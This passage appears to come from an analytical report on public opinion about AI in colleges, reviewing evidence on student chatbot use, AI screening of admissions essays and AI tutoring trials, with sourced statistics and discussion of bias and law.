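The contrast between how people describe their own AI use and how they describe other people's appears before college. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted from 25 September to 9 October 2025. One in ten said they do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% some of it and 23% a little, while 45% do not use chatbots for schoolwork. Yet 59% said that students at their school use chatbots to cheat at least somewhat often, including 34% who said extremely or very often, while 14% said rarely or never.

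Both sets of answers could be accurate. Students who do most of their schoolwork with AI help are not necessarily cheating, and in a school of 1,000 students, 50 who cheat regularly would be enough for cheating to happen very often. Among teens who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% thought cheating happened regularly. They may know more about it, or assume that others do what they have done or been tempted to do.

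Pew's question about whether chatbots are useful has a similar weakness. About half of all teens said chatbots had been at least somewhat helpful for "completing" schoolwork, but that could include having a chatbot do the whole assignment.

Michael Robb, head of research at the advocacy group Common Sense Media, told Education Week (2026) that both students and teachers have trouble telling cheating from appropriate use. *Student Generative Artificial Intelligence Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) illustrates the difficulty among British undergraduates. It reports that 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work, but only 12% put AI-generated text directly into it, up from 3% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. A polling company surveyed 1,054 full-time students in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank. Kortext, which sells AI study tools to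 universities, sponsored the survey.

HEPI contrasts two students' comments. One student used AI to summarize dense readings and generate drafts, "letting me focus on critical analysis and deeper understanding". Another wrote, "I'm not using my brain at all." Stephenson and Armstrong see the first as using AI to advance learning and the second as handing learning over to AI. A reader of the report showed the two comments to a colleague, who thought the first was just a fancy version of the second. The objection is fair, because the first student was using AI for two things that Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon count as potentially harmful, summarizing readings and drafting assignments. Whether that student learned more depends on how the student used the time saved, which no survey of this kind measures.

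Faculty mostly have a darker view of the problem. In the faculty survey by AAC&U and Elon University, 78% said that cheating on their campus had increased since generative AI tools became widely available, including 57% who said it had increased a lot. Another 18% didn't know. Seventy-three percent had dealt with AI-related integrity problems among their own students. AAC&U describes the sample as non-scientific, since it consisted of faculty the association already knew, and says the results cannot be generalized.

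College Board's *Faculty Express Near-Universal Concern That Student AI Use Undermines Original Writing* (2026) provides similar evidence. The organization, which runs the SAT admissions test, surveyed more than 3,000 US college faculty in summer 2025. Of these, 74% said students were using AI to write essays or papers, and 67% said students were using it to paraphrase or rewrite. Almost half believed that at least half of their students used AI for writing-related tasks. More than 84% agreed that AI reduces critical thinking, originality and deep engagement with the material. College Board doesn't explain in the announcement how it recruited the faculty, so it is unclear how well they represent the profession.

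Instructors see finished work, so they notice an essay that sounds like a chatbot but not the hour another student spent asking one about supply curves before writing the essay alone. Their evidence therefore tends to overstate misuse, while students' accounts of themselves tend to understate it. Instructors who report that "students" write essays with AI may also be describing only a few of them. If 8% of a class of 30 pasted in AI text, the instructor would see two or three such essays per assignment, enough to form an opinion.

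The instructors also disagreed about where cheating starts. In the AAC&U and Elon survey, 52% considered it cheating for a student to write a paper from a detailed AI-generated outline, while 47% thought it legitimate or were not sure. Whitford lists outlining among the potentially helpful uses in the Dartmouth study, and 35% of students in the national sample do it. When students write a paper themselves and then make edits recommended by AI, 45% of instructors thought this legitimate, and the other 55% thought it illegitimate or were not sure. Given this disagreement among instructors, it is not surprising that the public is split over whether students use AI to learn or to avoid learning.

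### What records of chatbot use add

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Records of students' conversations with chatbots avoid that problem, although someone still has to decide what each conversation was for. *AI in the Wild* (Karidi, Amir and Roll, 2026), one of the largest recent analyses of such records, uses 2,078 chat logs from 821 undergraduates at the Technion, a university in Israel. The logs came from assignments in six courses, mostly in mathematics, and contain 15,887 student messages with the AI's replies. Students submitted their logs voluntarily for a small amount of course credit.

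The researchers used an AI model, GPT-5 mini, to sort each message into one of six categories they adapted from Bloom's taxonomy, a standard classification of learning goals.

| Category | What the student asks for | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | A fact or definition | "What is the definition of a determinant?" |
| Understand | An explanation of why or how | "Can you explain why this formula works?" |
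| Apply | A solution, without an explanation | "Solve this integral." |
| Analyze | An interpretation of a text or argument | "Summarize the main argument and compare it to my solution." |
| Evaluate | A check of whether something is right | "Is my solution correct?" |
| Create | New, rewritten or edited text | "Rewrite this paragraph to be more concise." |

The model also labeled what each message was about. Roughly half concerned the task or subject, 30% an earlier AI reply, and 20% the student's own work.

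Most messages fell under "understand" (requests for explanations) or "apply" (requests for plain solutions), which fits both of Quinnipiac's answers. These two categories dominated in the mathematical courses, where students seldom referred to their own work. In courses with open-ended writing, students more often asked the AI to evaluate or create something, and more often showed it what they had done. The kind of assignment evidently affects how students use AI, so there may be no single answer for college students as a whole.

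Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, based on 500 conversations. Of these, 400 came from optional tools that teachers had designed to guide students with questions and hints. The other 100 came from StudyChat, a public collection of conversations from a US computer science course in which students could use an ordinary chatbot for all their coursework. GPT-5 scored each message on a scale from seeking answers to exploring ideas. On the ordinary chatbot, 92% of conversations were mainly answer-seeking and 2% exploratory, compared with 66.5% and 15.5% on the guided tools. Students used the guided tools heavily just before exams, and nearly 60% of one tool's use that semester fell in a single exam week.

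Students who seek answers are often still learning, so the 92% is not strong evidence that they use AI to avoid learning. One guided tool, which quizzed medical science students on past exam questions, scored the lowest of all five datasets for exploration, but Kobler and colleagues point out that these students were testing themselves, which teachers would welcome. The software also labeled 72% of that tool's conversations as assignment-related, while human raters put the figure at 7%. Even people find it hard to distinguish exploring from answer-seeking. Two experienced teachers who independently rated 100 of the conversations chose the same category only 59% of the time.

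*How Do I ...?* (2026), by other researchers, classified the student questions in StudyChat by type and found that procedural ones, which ask how to do something, predominate. A student who asks how to write a loop in Python may be learning to program or just getting the next line of the homework. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes another analysis of StudyChat, by Rinja and colleagues. Students whose conversations contained more explanations from the AI had higher average grades, and those who pasted in more assignment text had lower ones, but nothing significantly predicted grades in the researchers' broader model. The pattern also doesn't show that pasting causes low grades, since students who are already struggling may paste more.

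Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, did an earlier and much larger analysis for its 2025 education report. It covered 574,740 academic conversations from an 18-day period, selected from a million conversations by people with university email addresses, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* explains that the software Anthropic used removes personal content and reports only overall patterns.

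Anthropic sorted the conversations by whether the user wanted a problem solved or something produced, and by whether the user asked for it directly or worked toward it with Claude. Each of the four combinations made up between 23% and 29% of conversations, so direct requests and collaboration were about equally common. This split doesn't show whether students were learning, because a direct request could be for an explanation, and a long collaboration could produce an essay the student barely understands. Some requests were clearly improper, such as rewriting text to get past plagiarism checks.

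Computer science students were also overrepresented in Anthropic's sample, making up 38.6% of the users but only 5.4% of US students. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, suspected that some of the "students" were teachers preparing classes. An 18-day sample could also fall when students are revising for finals or hardly studying at all. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

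Chat logs don't record what students did before or after using the chatbot. "Solve this integral" might come from a student who hasn't tried the problem, or from one who has worked on it for an hour and wants to compare answers. Students who avoid AI leave no logs, and those who have it write their essays are presumably less willing to share theirs with researchers, even for course credit. Karidi and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers may differ from other students, and they did not check the model's labels against human ones.

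A single conversation can contain both kinds of use. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) classified 49% of students' ChatGPT conversations as augmentation (AI supporting the student's work), 26% as automation (AI doing the work) and 18% as a mixture of the two.

### How much of the 47 to 42 split can be judged

Good evidence shows that what respondents on both sides described does happen. Getting explanations is the use students report most often, and it also appears in their chat logs. About one in ten students in the US and UK surveys admitted to handing in AI text mostly unchanged, and the true share is likely higher because students have good reason to play this down.

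Whether students are "more likely" to use AI to learn or to avoid learning depends on what one counts. Counting students by their own reports favors learning, since 61% say they use AI for explanations and 8% say they paste in its text. Counting conversations can favor avoiding learning, as it does in the StudyChat data under Kobler and colleagues' definition. Counting hours might give a different result, but none of these studies measured hours. Respondents who agreed on every fact about students could therefore still split between "avoid learning" and "help them learn" if they counted different things.

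Surveys and logs also can't show whether students end up knowing more or less. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), 70% of students thought AI improved their understanding of course material, but this is weak evidence because people often mistake an explanation that reads smoothly for one they have absorbed. Measuring the effect requires a trial that tests students afterward without AI.

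Quinnipiac's result would be easier to check if the poll had asked for a number, such as how many students out of 100 hand in work that AI wrote for them. Researchers could then have compared the public's estimate with the 8% of US students who admit to pasting in AI text, or with a better figure from an indirect survey. The 47% figure measures how widespread suspicion of students is, but not how much misuse people have in mind.

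## Should colleges use AI to screen applications?

Respondents rejected AI screening more clearly than the other three practices in the April survey. Asked about colleges "using AI tools in screening new student applications", 59% opposed it, 30% supported it and 10% had no opinion. Tim Malloy, the poll's analyst, took this as a preference for "human eyeballs over faceless algorithms". But the interviewers did not say whether a person would still read the application and make the decision.

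### What "screening" covers

Respondents could have pictured anything from software that copies grades into a database to software that rejects applicants. Gecker's Associated Press article *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (2025) describes several current uses. EDUCAUSE's *Behind the Algorithm* (2026), the outline of a conference session on AI in admissions, includes another use, predicting which applicants would accept a place.

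| Use | Example | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Georgia Tech's tool records the courses transfer students took elsewhere | Give a student the wrong number of credits |
| Summarizing files | Stony Brook University has tested summaries of essays and recommendation letters | Leave out the detail that would have changed an officer's mind |
| Checking authorship | Caltech's chatbot interviews applicants on video about their research projects, and faculty review the video | Cast doubt on honest work |
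| Scoring essays | Virginia Tech's model scores short essays alongside a human reader | Give an essay the wrong score |
| Predicting enrollment | Colleges estimate who would come if admitted | Favor people for reasons unrelated to merit |
| Ranking applicants | A former system at the University of Texas at Austin estimated each applicant's chance of admission | Keep a strong application from getting a full reading |

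Someone who objects to the last of these may not mind the first. But some people object even to AI that only advises. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill received many complaints in 2025 after its student newspaper reported that AI was evaluating the grammar and style of applicants' essays. The university says on its website that AI supplies "data points" and that trained people evaluate every application. Complaints are not a random sample, but they suggest that some of the people who told Quinnipiac they were opposed would still have been opposed if promised a human decision.

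There is no reliable count of colleges that screen applications with AI. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites industry surveys suggesting that about half of admissions offices used AI tools by 2023, but that could include offices that only had a chatbot answering questions about deadlines. Ruby Bhattacharya of the National Association for College Admission Counseling told Gecker that the practice was too new to measure easily, and some colleges prefer not to discuss it. Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reports that admissions departments "across the country" are turning to AI for essays and transcripts, but this does not show how many.

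### How Virginia Tech scores essays

Virginia Tech (2025) has explained its system in some detail. Applicants to this public university write four short essays. Two people used to score each one on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores were more than four points apart. For applications that opened in August 2025, the university replaced one of the two people with a language model:

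1. A member of the admissions team reads and scores the essay.
2. The model, which the university's researchers trained on past essays and the scoring rubric, scores it too.
3. If the scores are within two points of each other, the model has confirmed the human score.
4. If they are further apart, a second person reads the essay.
5. Admissions staff decide on the application as a whole.

If a person gives an essay 9, a second person reads it if the model gives it 6, but not if the model gives it 7. Under the old rule, a 9 and a 5 from two people would not have triggered another reading, so smaller disagreements now do. But most applicants presumably now have one human reader per essay instead of two. A model trained on past essays may also have picked up the readers' habits. If readers have tended to mark down an unusual kind of essay, the model could confirm a low score that a second person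 would have questioned.

Virginia Tech's reason for using AI is the number of applications it receives. It had a record 57,622 for fall 2025, 10.2% more than the year before, for about 7,000 places. Even with 200 readers, it was sending out decisions later and later. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) add that AI makes scoring more consistent and avoids a higher application fee.

Juan Espinoza, who runs enrollment at Virginia Tech, told Gecker that the tool would save at least 8,000 hours and let the university send decisions in late January, a month sooner than usual. The estimate of hours saved looks slightly high. Four essays from each of 57,622 applicants make about 230,000 essays. A person takes two minutes per essay on average, so reading them all once would take about 7,700 hours. Second readings also reduce the saving, by about 770 hours if one essay in ten needed one.

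These are also forecasts about speed, made in the tool's first season. Virginia Tech says its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement gives no error rates. Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads the research, also worked on *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions*, which used applications from nearly 310,000 students in 2008 and 2009. Times Higher Education's *Using AI in admissions ‘more equitable and transparent’* covered that study's case for AI. Even so, a team that builds a tool is not the ideal judge of it. Espinoza said colleagues at other colleges had told him, "You roll this out, we're watching you".

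### Why Texas dropped an earlier system

From 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a statistical model called GRADE to help review applications to its PhD program. The model was trained on the department's past admissions decisions. It estimated each new applicant's chance of admission from their grades, test scores, previous universities and the words in their recommendation letters, and reviewers used the estimate to decide how closely to read the application. GRADE's developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, reported that this cut reviewing time by at least 74%. At least one person still looked at every application.

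The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, saying that changes in the data and software had made the system increasingly hard to maintain. Critics, however, complained that a model trained on past decisions would repeat the preferences behind them, such as one for graduates of prestigious universities.

The department's explanation also applies to newer systems. A model learns from old applications, and applications change. Since ChatGPT came out, many applicants have had AI write their essays, so a model trained on earlier essays is now scoring a different kind of text.

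### Checking essays for AI writing

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, measured the rise in AI-written essays across 7,462 applications to a large American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. They ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it labeled AI-written with high confidence. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one such essay, although the program prohibited AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. GPTZero flagged almost none of the essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably explain little of the rise.

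The admissions office did not use a detector, yet applicants who submitted AI-written essays did worse. After adjusting for about 400 applicant characteristics, the researchers estimated that each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by 1.5 percentage points, or about 3.5 points for the typical applicant who used AI. When they also adjusted for essay quality, the estimated penalty rose to about 6 points. Admissions officers seem to have penalized applicants whose essays they suspected were AI-written, though unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of the gap.

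Their suspicions were often wrong. The researchers gave five officers up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI-written. Given one essay of each kind, an officer would have picked the AI-written one about 70% of the time. About a third of the essays the officers thought more likely to be AI-written were not, according to GPTZero. The program overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results.

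This complicates the preference for human readers. Checking essays with a detector counts as AI screening if Q34 is read literally, but in this program it would probably have led to fewer false accusations than the officers' guesses did. *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays* nevertheless advises medical schools against using software to flag individual applicants, because a "cat-and-mouse game" would erode trust and could produce unjust outcomes. It estimated that applicants wrote about 10% of essays with AI in the first cycle after the tools became widely available, and found no link between AI use and admission at the one school it covered. Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to low-income applicants from families new to college, makes a more modest request in *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, asking admissions offices to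 disclose how they check for AI.

### How accurate AI scores are

There is no objectively correct admissions decision to check against, so researchers usually measure accuracy as agreement with people. Isley and colleagues had a language model grade essays on seven qualities, including grammar, clarity and commitment to public service, and combined the grades into one score. The score had a correlation of 0.70 with admissions officers' ratings, so it accounted for about half of the variation in them. The researchers had weighted the grades to fit those officers' ratings, so an off-the-shelf model might do worse.

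Tests on essays from outside admissions had similar results. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared AI models with human graders on three public collections of essays. Agreement on overall scores was about 0.6 for strong models, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements count for more. The models agreed less with people on individual qualities of the essays, and they consistently graded grammar more harshly.

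Staff at Purdue have used AI to score real applications, though for a summer research program. In *Using Large Language Models to Support High-Volume Application Review* (Aggarwal, Kobak and Howarter, 2026), OpenAI models scored about 1,200 statements of purpose from 0 to 3 on each of six criteria. The models' scores disagreed more on weaker statements. That may not matter much for a program that takes only the best applicants, but it would matter to a college using the scores to decide whom to reject early.

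Other systems predict the admissions decision itself. The system in *LLM-Augmented and Fair Machine Learning Framework for University Admission Prediction* (Abbadi, Himeur and colleagues, 2025) predicted it correctly for 91% of the applicants in a set of more than 2,000 student records. Such figures are hard to judge without the admission rate. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, which admitted 5.4% of applicants, a program that rejected everyone would be right almost 95% of the time.

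Lee and colleagues ran a randomized trial there during real admissions, which makes it stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. The selective US university had stopped requiring test scores and wanted a signal to help officers decide which applications to read first. The researchers built two models that predicted admission from past decisions. When one admitted and one rejected applicant were picked at random, each model scored the admitted one higher between 81% and 88% of the time, depending on the year and admissions round. The models differed only in whether they had learned from one or two years of applications, yet they gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. Their scores differed most often in the middle of the range, where decisions are hardest.

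For each applicant, officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers treated the score as one piece of information among many, and that arbitrary differences between the models' scores mostly did not affect decisions.

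That is less reassuring than it first appears. The 95% range for the effect runs from about −0.2 to +1.1 percentage points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 points, which the trial cannot rule out, would raise an applicant's chance of admission by more than a quarter. Every applicant also had a score, so the trial does not show how officers would have decided without one. If both models undervalued the same people, the trial would not detect it.

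### Bias by race, income and language

To test for bias, researchers can give an AI model the same application twice and change one detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this with 1,500 synthetic applications and asked seven language models to admit or reject each applicant and explain why. Changing details such as the applicant's name or stated race shifted admission rates by about 3 to 6 percentage points in six of the models, in favor of women and minority applicants. The models rarely gave race or gender as a reason. The seventh model, Grok 4.1 Fast, may still have been biased, but the researchers' test for unstated bias did not flag it because it discussed demographics so openly.

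A shift toward minority applicants is still a problem for a college, because the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023. A college whose software is influenced by applicants' names could be breaking the law without knowing it.

AI models may favor poorer applicants when they decide on applications directly but penalize them when they write code to score applications. In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 applicants whose grades, test scores and family incomes were related roughly as they are in real data, and had four small open models decide on them for 60 colleges. When the models gave only a decision, applicants who qualified for a fee waiver had between 1.9 and 5.9 times the odds of admission of otherwise similar applicants, and those who were first in their family to attend college had a similar advantage. In *FairCoder*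 (2025), researchers asked AI models to write code for scoring applicants, and the code gave higher scores to people whose parents had advanced degrees.

The wording of the request also affected the results in Nghiem and colleagues' study. One model, Llama, rejected nearly everyone when asked only for a decision, but admitted plausible numbers when also asked for a reason. These were small models that are now well out of date, and a current one would probably give more sensible results. The study still shows why a college should test the exact instructions it plans to use as well as the model.

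Language is a more direct concern for essay scoring because harsh marks for grammar most affect people writing in a second language. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), scoring errors for non-native English writers increased when the model correctly identified them as non-native. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found relatively little bias between Asian and other writers, or between younger and older ones, in seven of the eight models it tested, although the differences in error reached 5% on two types of essay. None of this research tested Virginia Tech's model, which the university trained for its own essays.

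### Would human readers be fairer?

Opponents of AI screening argue that software trained on past decisions inherits their flaws. In Lee and colleagues' trial, for example, the models learned from a university's earlier admissions decisions, and the data included whether an applicant had family ties to the university. If officers had favored the children of alumni, a model could learn to do the same, and its scores could still appear neutral.

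Defenders reply that human readers have the same preferences, but that these are harder to detect in people. A college can run 10,000 applications through a model twice with different names and measure the difference, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, but it can't ask an officer to forget a file before rereading it. Abbadi and colleagues tested their own system and found a 9% gap between men and women. The defenders' reply is good when colleges run these tests and publish the results. If colleges keep the results private, applicants have to trust that the software is fair.

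Another objection is that software can't explain its decisions. Language models give reasons, but Arcuschin and colleagues found that these can omit something that changed the decision. Simpler models are easier to inspect, such as logistic regression, a standard method that shows how much each factor counts. In Abbadi and colleagues' study, it was 89.5% accurate, only 1.5 points below the most complex system. Colleges already seldom explain rejections, and applicants to the public policy program couldn't know that an officer had marked them down on a hunch about AI.

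Human readers are also rushed. Virginia Tech's readers spend two minutes on each essay, or eight minutes on everything an applicant wrote. *Artificial Intelligence in Fellowship Leadership*, an article on the training of doctors, cites an analysis of more than 6,400 applications for hospital residencies, nearly half of which may not have received a full assessment because of the reviewing workload. According to *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, a review of research, one tool identified 20 residency candidates whom human screening had overlooked. "Humans get tired," Espinoza told Gecker, and "the AI does not get tired." But a biased model is consistently unfair to the same kind of applicant, whereas a tired reader's unfairness is random.

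Most colleges that discuss their systems promise that people make the final decision, but how much this protects applicants depends on those people. Lee and colleagues describe a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania where staff who used their own judgment alongside a risk score reduced the racial gap in investigation rates from 20% to 9%. But in Kentucky, when judges overrode a bail algorithm's recommendations, they treated Black defendants more harshly than comparable white ones.

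Some objections to AI screening remain even if it is more accurate. An applicant who writes about a parent's death may feel entitled to have a person read the essay, even if a model would give it the same score. Many colleges also make applicants certify that they have not misused AI in their essays, and those applicants might understandably resent having AI grade them. Virginia Tech's system gives applicants a human reader for every essay, but a system that used AI to decide which applications to read would not.

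Evidence on what applicants want is thin. EdScoop's *Should AI be allowed in the college application process?* reports on a survey of 1,000 recent applicants by Acuity Insights, a company that sells services to colleges. Only 26% wanted to ban AI from the admissions process, while 74% wanted clear guidelines on its use in applications. Much of the survey was about applicants' own use of AI, which may explain why the results seem much more favorable to AI than Quinnipiac's, in which 66% opposed AI screening even among 18- to 34-year-olds. Applicants who want to brainstorm with a chatbot may not want one to score their essays.

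### The law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI systems meant to decide school or college admissions as high-risk. Their developers must manage risks, check training data for bias and document how the systems work. Colleges must assign people to oversee the systems and must tell applicants they are using them. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, which could include software that only digitizes transcripts, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The EU's older data protection law already restricts significant decisions made entirely by machine.

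The United States has no federal law on AI in admissions, although civil rights law applies to discrimination by either a person or a program. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI that covered enrollment in education. Legislators delayed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law on automated decisions, including those about education. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

California's privacy regulations also cover automated decisions about admission to academic programs, and businesses must comply from the same date. The regulations apply only to for-profit businesses, not public universities or nonprofit colleges, and only to technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making. They probably wouldn't apply to a for-profit college that copied Virginia Tech's system, in which a person reads every essay and people make the decisions.

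## Should colleges use AI to tutor students?

Americans were much more evenly divided on AI tutoring than on AI screening. In the April survey, 52% said they would oppose "colleges and universities using AI to tutor students", 44% said they would support it and 5% had no opinion. The opponents' 8-point lead only just exceeds its margin of error. About half of Republicans and about half of men supported the idea.

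The question did not specify what, if anything, the AI would replace. A college might use an AI tutor to replace the graduate students who staff its math help center, to supplement them, or to cover the hours when the center is closed. A respondent who opposed replacing the staff but welcomed after-hours help could give only one answer. The interviewers also did not say whether students would have to use the tutor or whether an ordinary chatbot would count as one.

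### Why a poll on schools found majority support

PDK International, a professional association for educators, runs a yearly poll on public schools, and its results on AI tutoring look very different. PDK's *CTE Programs, Student Belonging, School Safety, and Addressing Teacher Shortages are Priorities* (2025) reports that 60% of 1,005 adults supported AI tutoring in June 2025, down from 65% in 2024. The 2025 figure appears to be PDK's latest on this question.

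The two polls asked about different things, so the 16-point drop from that figure to Quinnipiac's 44% ten months later may not reflect a change in opinion. PDK (2025) described the practice as "To tutor students via interactive computer applications". Many people will have thought of the math and reading software that schools have used for decades, which is less alarming than a machine doing a tutor's job. PDK also asked about tutoring as one of four uses of AI, in random order. Another was students preparing their homework with AI, and tutoring may sound harmless after that. Quinnipiac's respondents had just heard questions about students avoiding learning and colleges screening applicants.

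Even PDK's own fall from 65% to 60% is uncertain. In 2024, according to PDK (2024), Langer Research ran the poll online with a panel recruited at random. In 2025 a university polling center did it by telephone. Chance alone could also account for most of the change. The 2024 sample of 1,009 had a design effect of 1.12, so it was as precise as about 901 unweighted interviews. If the 2025 sample lost no precision to weighting, the margin on the change is

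1.96 × √[(0.65 × 0.35)/901 + (0.60 × 0.40)/1,005] = 4.3 points

and any weighting in 2025 would push it closer to 5. Support for the other three uses fell as well, by 13 points for lesson plans, 10 for test practice and 5 for homework. Either Americans cooled on AI in schools or people are less favorable on the phone than online, and the figures can't separate the two.

Support in the PDK poll was also mild. Only 13% strongly favored AI tutoring, 52% favored it but not strongly, and 33% opposed it (PDK, 2024). Jonathan Collins, a political scientist at Columbia University's Teachers College, saw similarly mild answers in 2025 and thought opinions could still shift (Prothero, 2025). Quinnipiac didn't ask how strongly people felt, so the 52% support it found could be just as mild.

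### How an AI tutor differs from a chatbot

An ordinary chatbot tries to answer a student's question. An AI tutor usually runs on the same kind of language model, but its designers add instructions and materials that change how it responds.

Take a statistics student who has to find the standard error of a mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size. The standard deviation is 12 and the sample size is 36, so the answer is 12/6, or 2. The student has forgotten the square root and gets 0.33. A chatbot asked for the answer gives 2, probably with the working. A tutor would go through something like these steps:

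1. It asks for the student's own attempt before giving any help.
2. It compares the attempt with a solution that the instructor supplied, and finds the step that went wrong.
3. It gives a hint, for example by asking what should happen to the standard error if the sample were four times as large.
4. It gives a fuller explanation only if the student is still stuck after another try.

Many AI tutors also draw on course materials. When a student asks a question, the software searches the textbook and lecture notes for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, makes the tutor more likely to use the definitions and notation that will be on the exam.

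Instructors can now build such tutors themselves, mostly by writing instructions in plain English. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports that most participating instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. The models did not always follow the instructions. One instructor rewrote them several times, but the tutor "kept giving out details and answering discussion questions". Another never released a tutor because its answers weren't accurate enough and there was no time to improve it.

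The distinction between tutors and chatbots has also become less clear. In summer 2025, OpenAI added a "study mode" to ChatGPT that coaches users toward an answer, as Prothero noted. Students can leave that mode at any time, and those who dislike a college's tutor can use an ordinary chatbot instead. Even on guided tools, two-thirds of the conversations in the chat logs that Kobler and colleagues studied were mainly about getting answers.

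### Better practice, worse exams

A trial in a Turkish high school shows why these design choices matter, and why it isn't enough to look at the work students do with AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) assigned 839 students to practice math with their usual notes and textbooks, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a guarded version of the same model that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. Afterward, all of them took an exam without AI.

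With the average score of the students who had no AI set to 100 each time, the results were roughly as follows.

| Group | Practice problems, with AI | Exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| Plain chatbot | 148 | 83 |
| Guarded tutor | 227 | 99 |

During practice, the students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those with no AI, but on the exam they scored 17% lower. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was working very well. Presumably many students with the chatbot copied answers instead of practicing.

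Researchers usually express such effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread, so they can compare tests with different scales. The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 0.19 SD, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The guarded tutor's effect was −0.01 SD, which is practically zero.

Students who used the guarded tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than students with a textbook. The tutor's hints only prevented the harm, though it is often described as the success of this trial. The difference between practice scores and learning matters to a college thinking of buying an AI tutor, because vendors can easily show how well students do while they are using the product.

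### Trials with college students

Trials in colleges have mostly had better results. The largest, by Li and colleagues, covered 7,200 students from spring 2025 to spring 2026, in 55 classes on applied subjects such as statistics, data analytics and forecasting. The researchers grouped similar classes and randomly chose which would introduce AI immediately and which would wait a term. They compared each class with its own past. If exam scores rose by 5 points in the AI classes and by 2 points in the waiting classes, they would credit AI with the 3-point difference.

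In an analysis limited to proctored, in-person exams, which covered 4,768 students, AI raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations (SD), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The 95% range runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true effect could be anything from barely noticeable to very large. For comparison, the median effect in trials of school programs is about 0.10 SD.

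However, the trial tested other uses of AI besides tutoring. Eighteen classes had AI tutors for practice and exam preparation, and 19 had coaching agents that questioned students. Others had simulations, role-play or help with finding course materials, and most classes combined several of these. The trial was too small to show which uses worked. The instructors had also volunteered, and instructors who adopt AI reluctantly might get less out of it.

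Li and colleagues attribute the gain to letting instructors design the AI for their own students. They contrast the result with earlier trials in which students did worse, including the one in Turkey and Liu and colleagues' 2026 university trial of an AI tutor built into courses. The explanation is plausible, but Li's trial didn't test it, because no class received a tutor designed by someone other than its instructor. Differences in the subjects, the students or the AI models could also account for the contrast.

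An off-the-shelf chatbot can help too, under the right conditions. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students in a randomly chosen half of the lab sessions were allowed to use AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterward, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD).

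The fixed study period may partly explain why a plain chatbot helped at Middlebury but did harm in Turkey. Middlebury students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching, but about the same time overall. A student doing homework can spend the time saved on something other than studying. What students asked the AI to do also seems to matter. A week later, those who had used it mainly for explanations were 0.24 SD ahead of the students without it, while those who had it do the writing were 0.24 SD behind. The second figure comes from very few students and could easily be due to chance. Students also chose how to use AI, so neither figure is a clean comparison.

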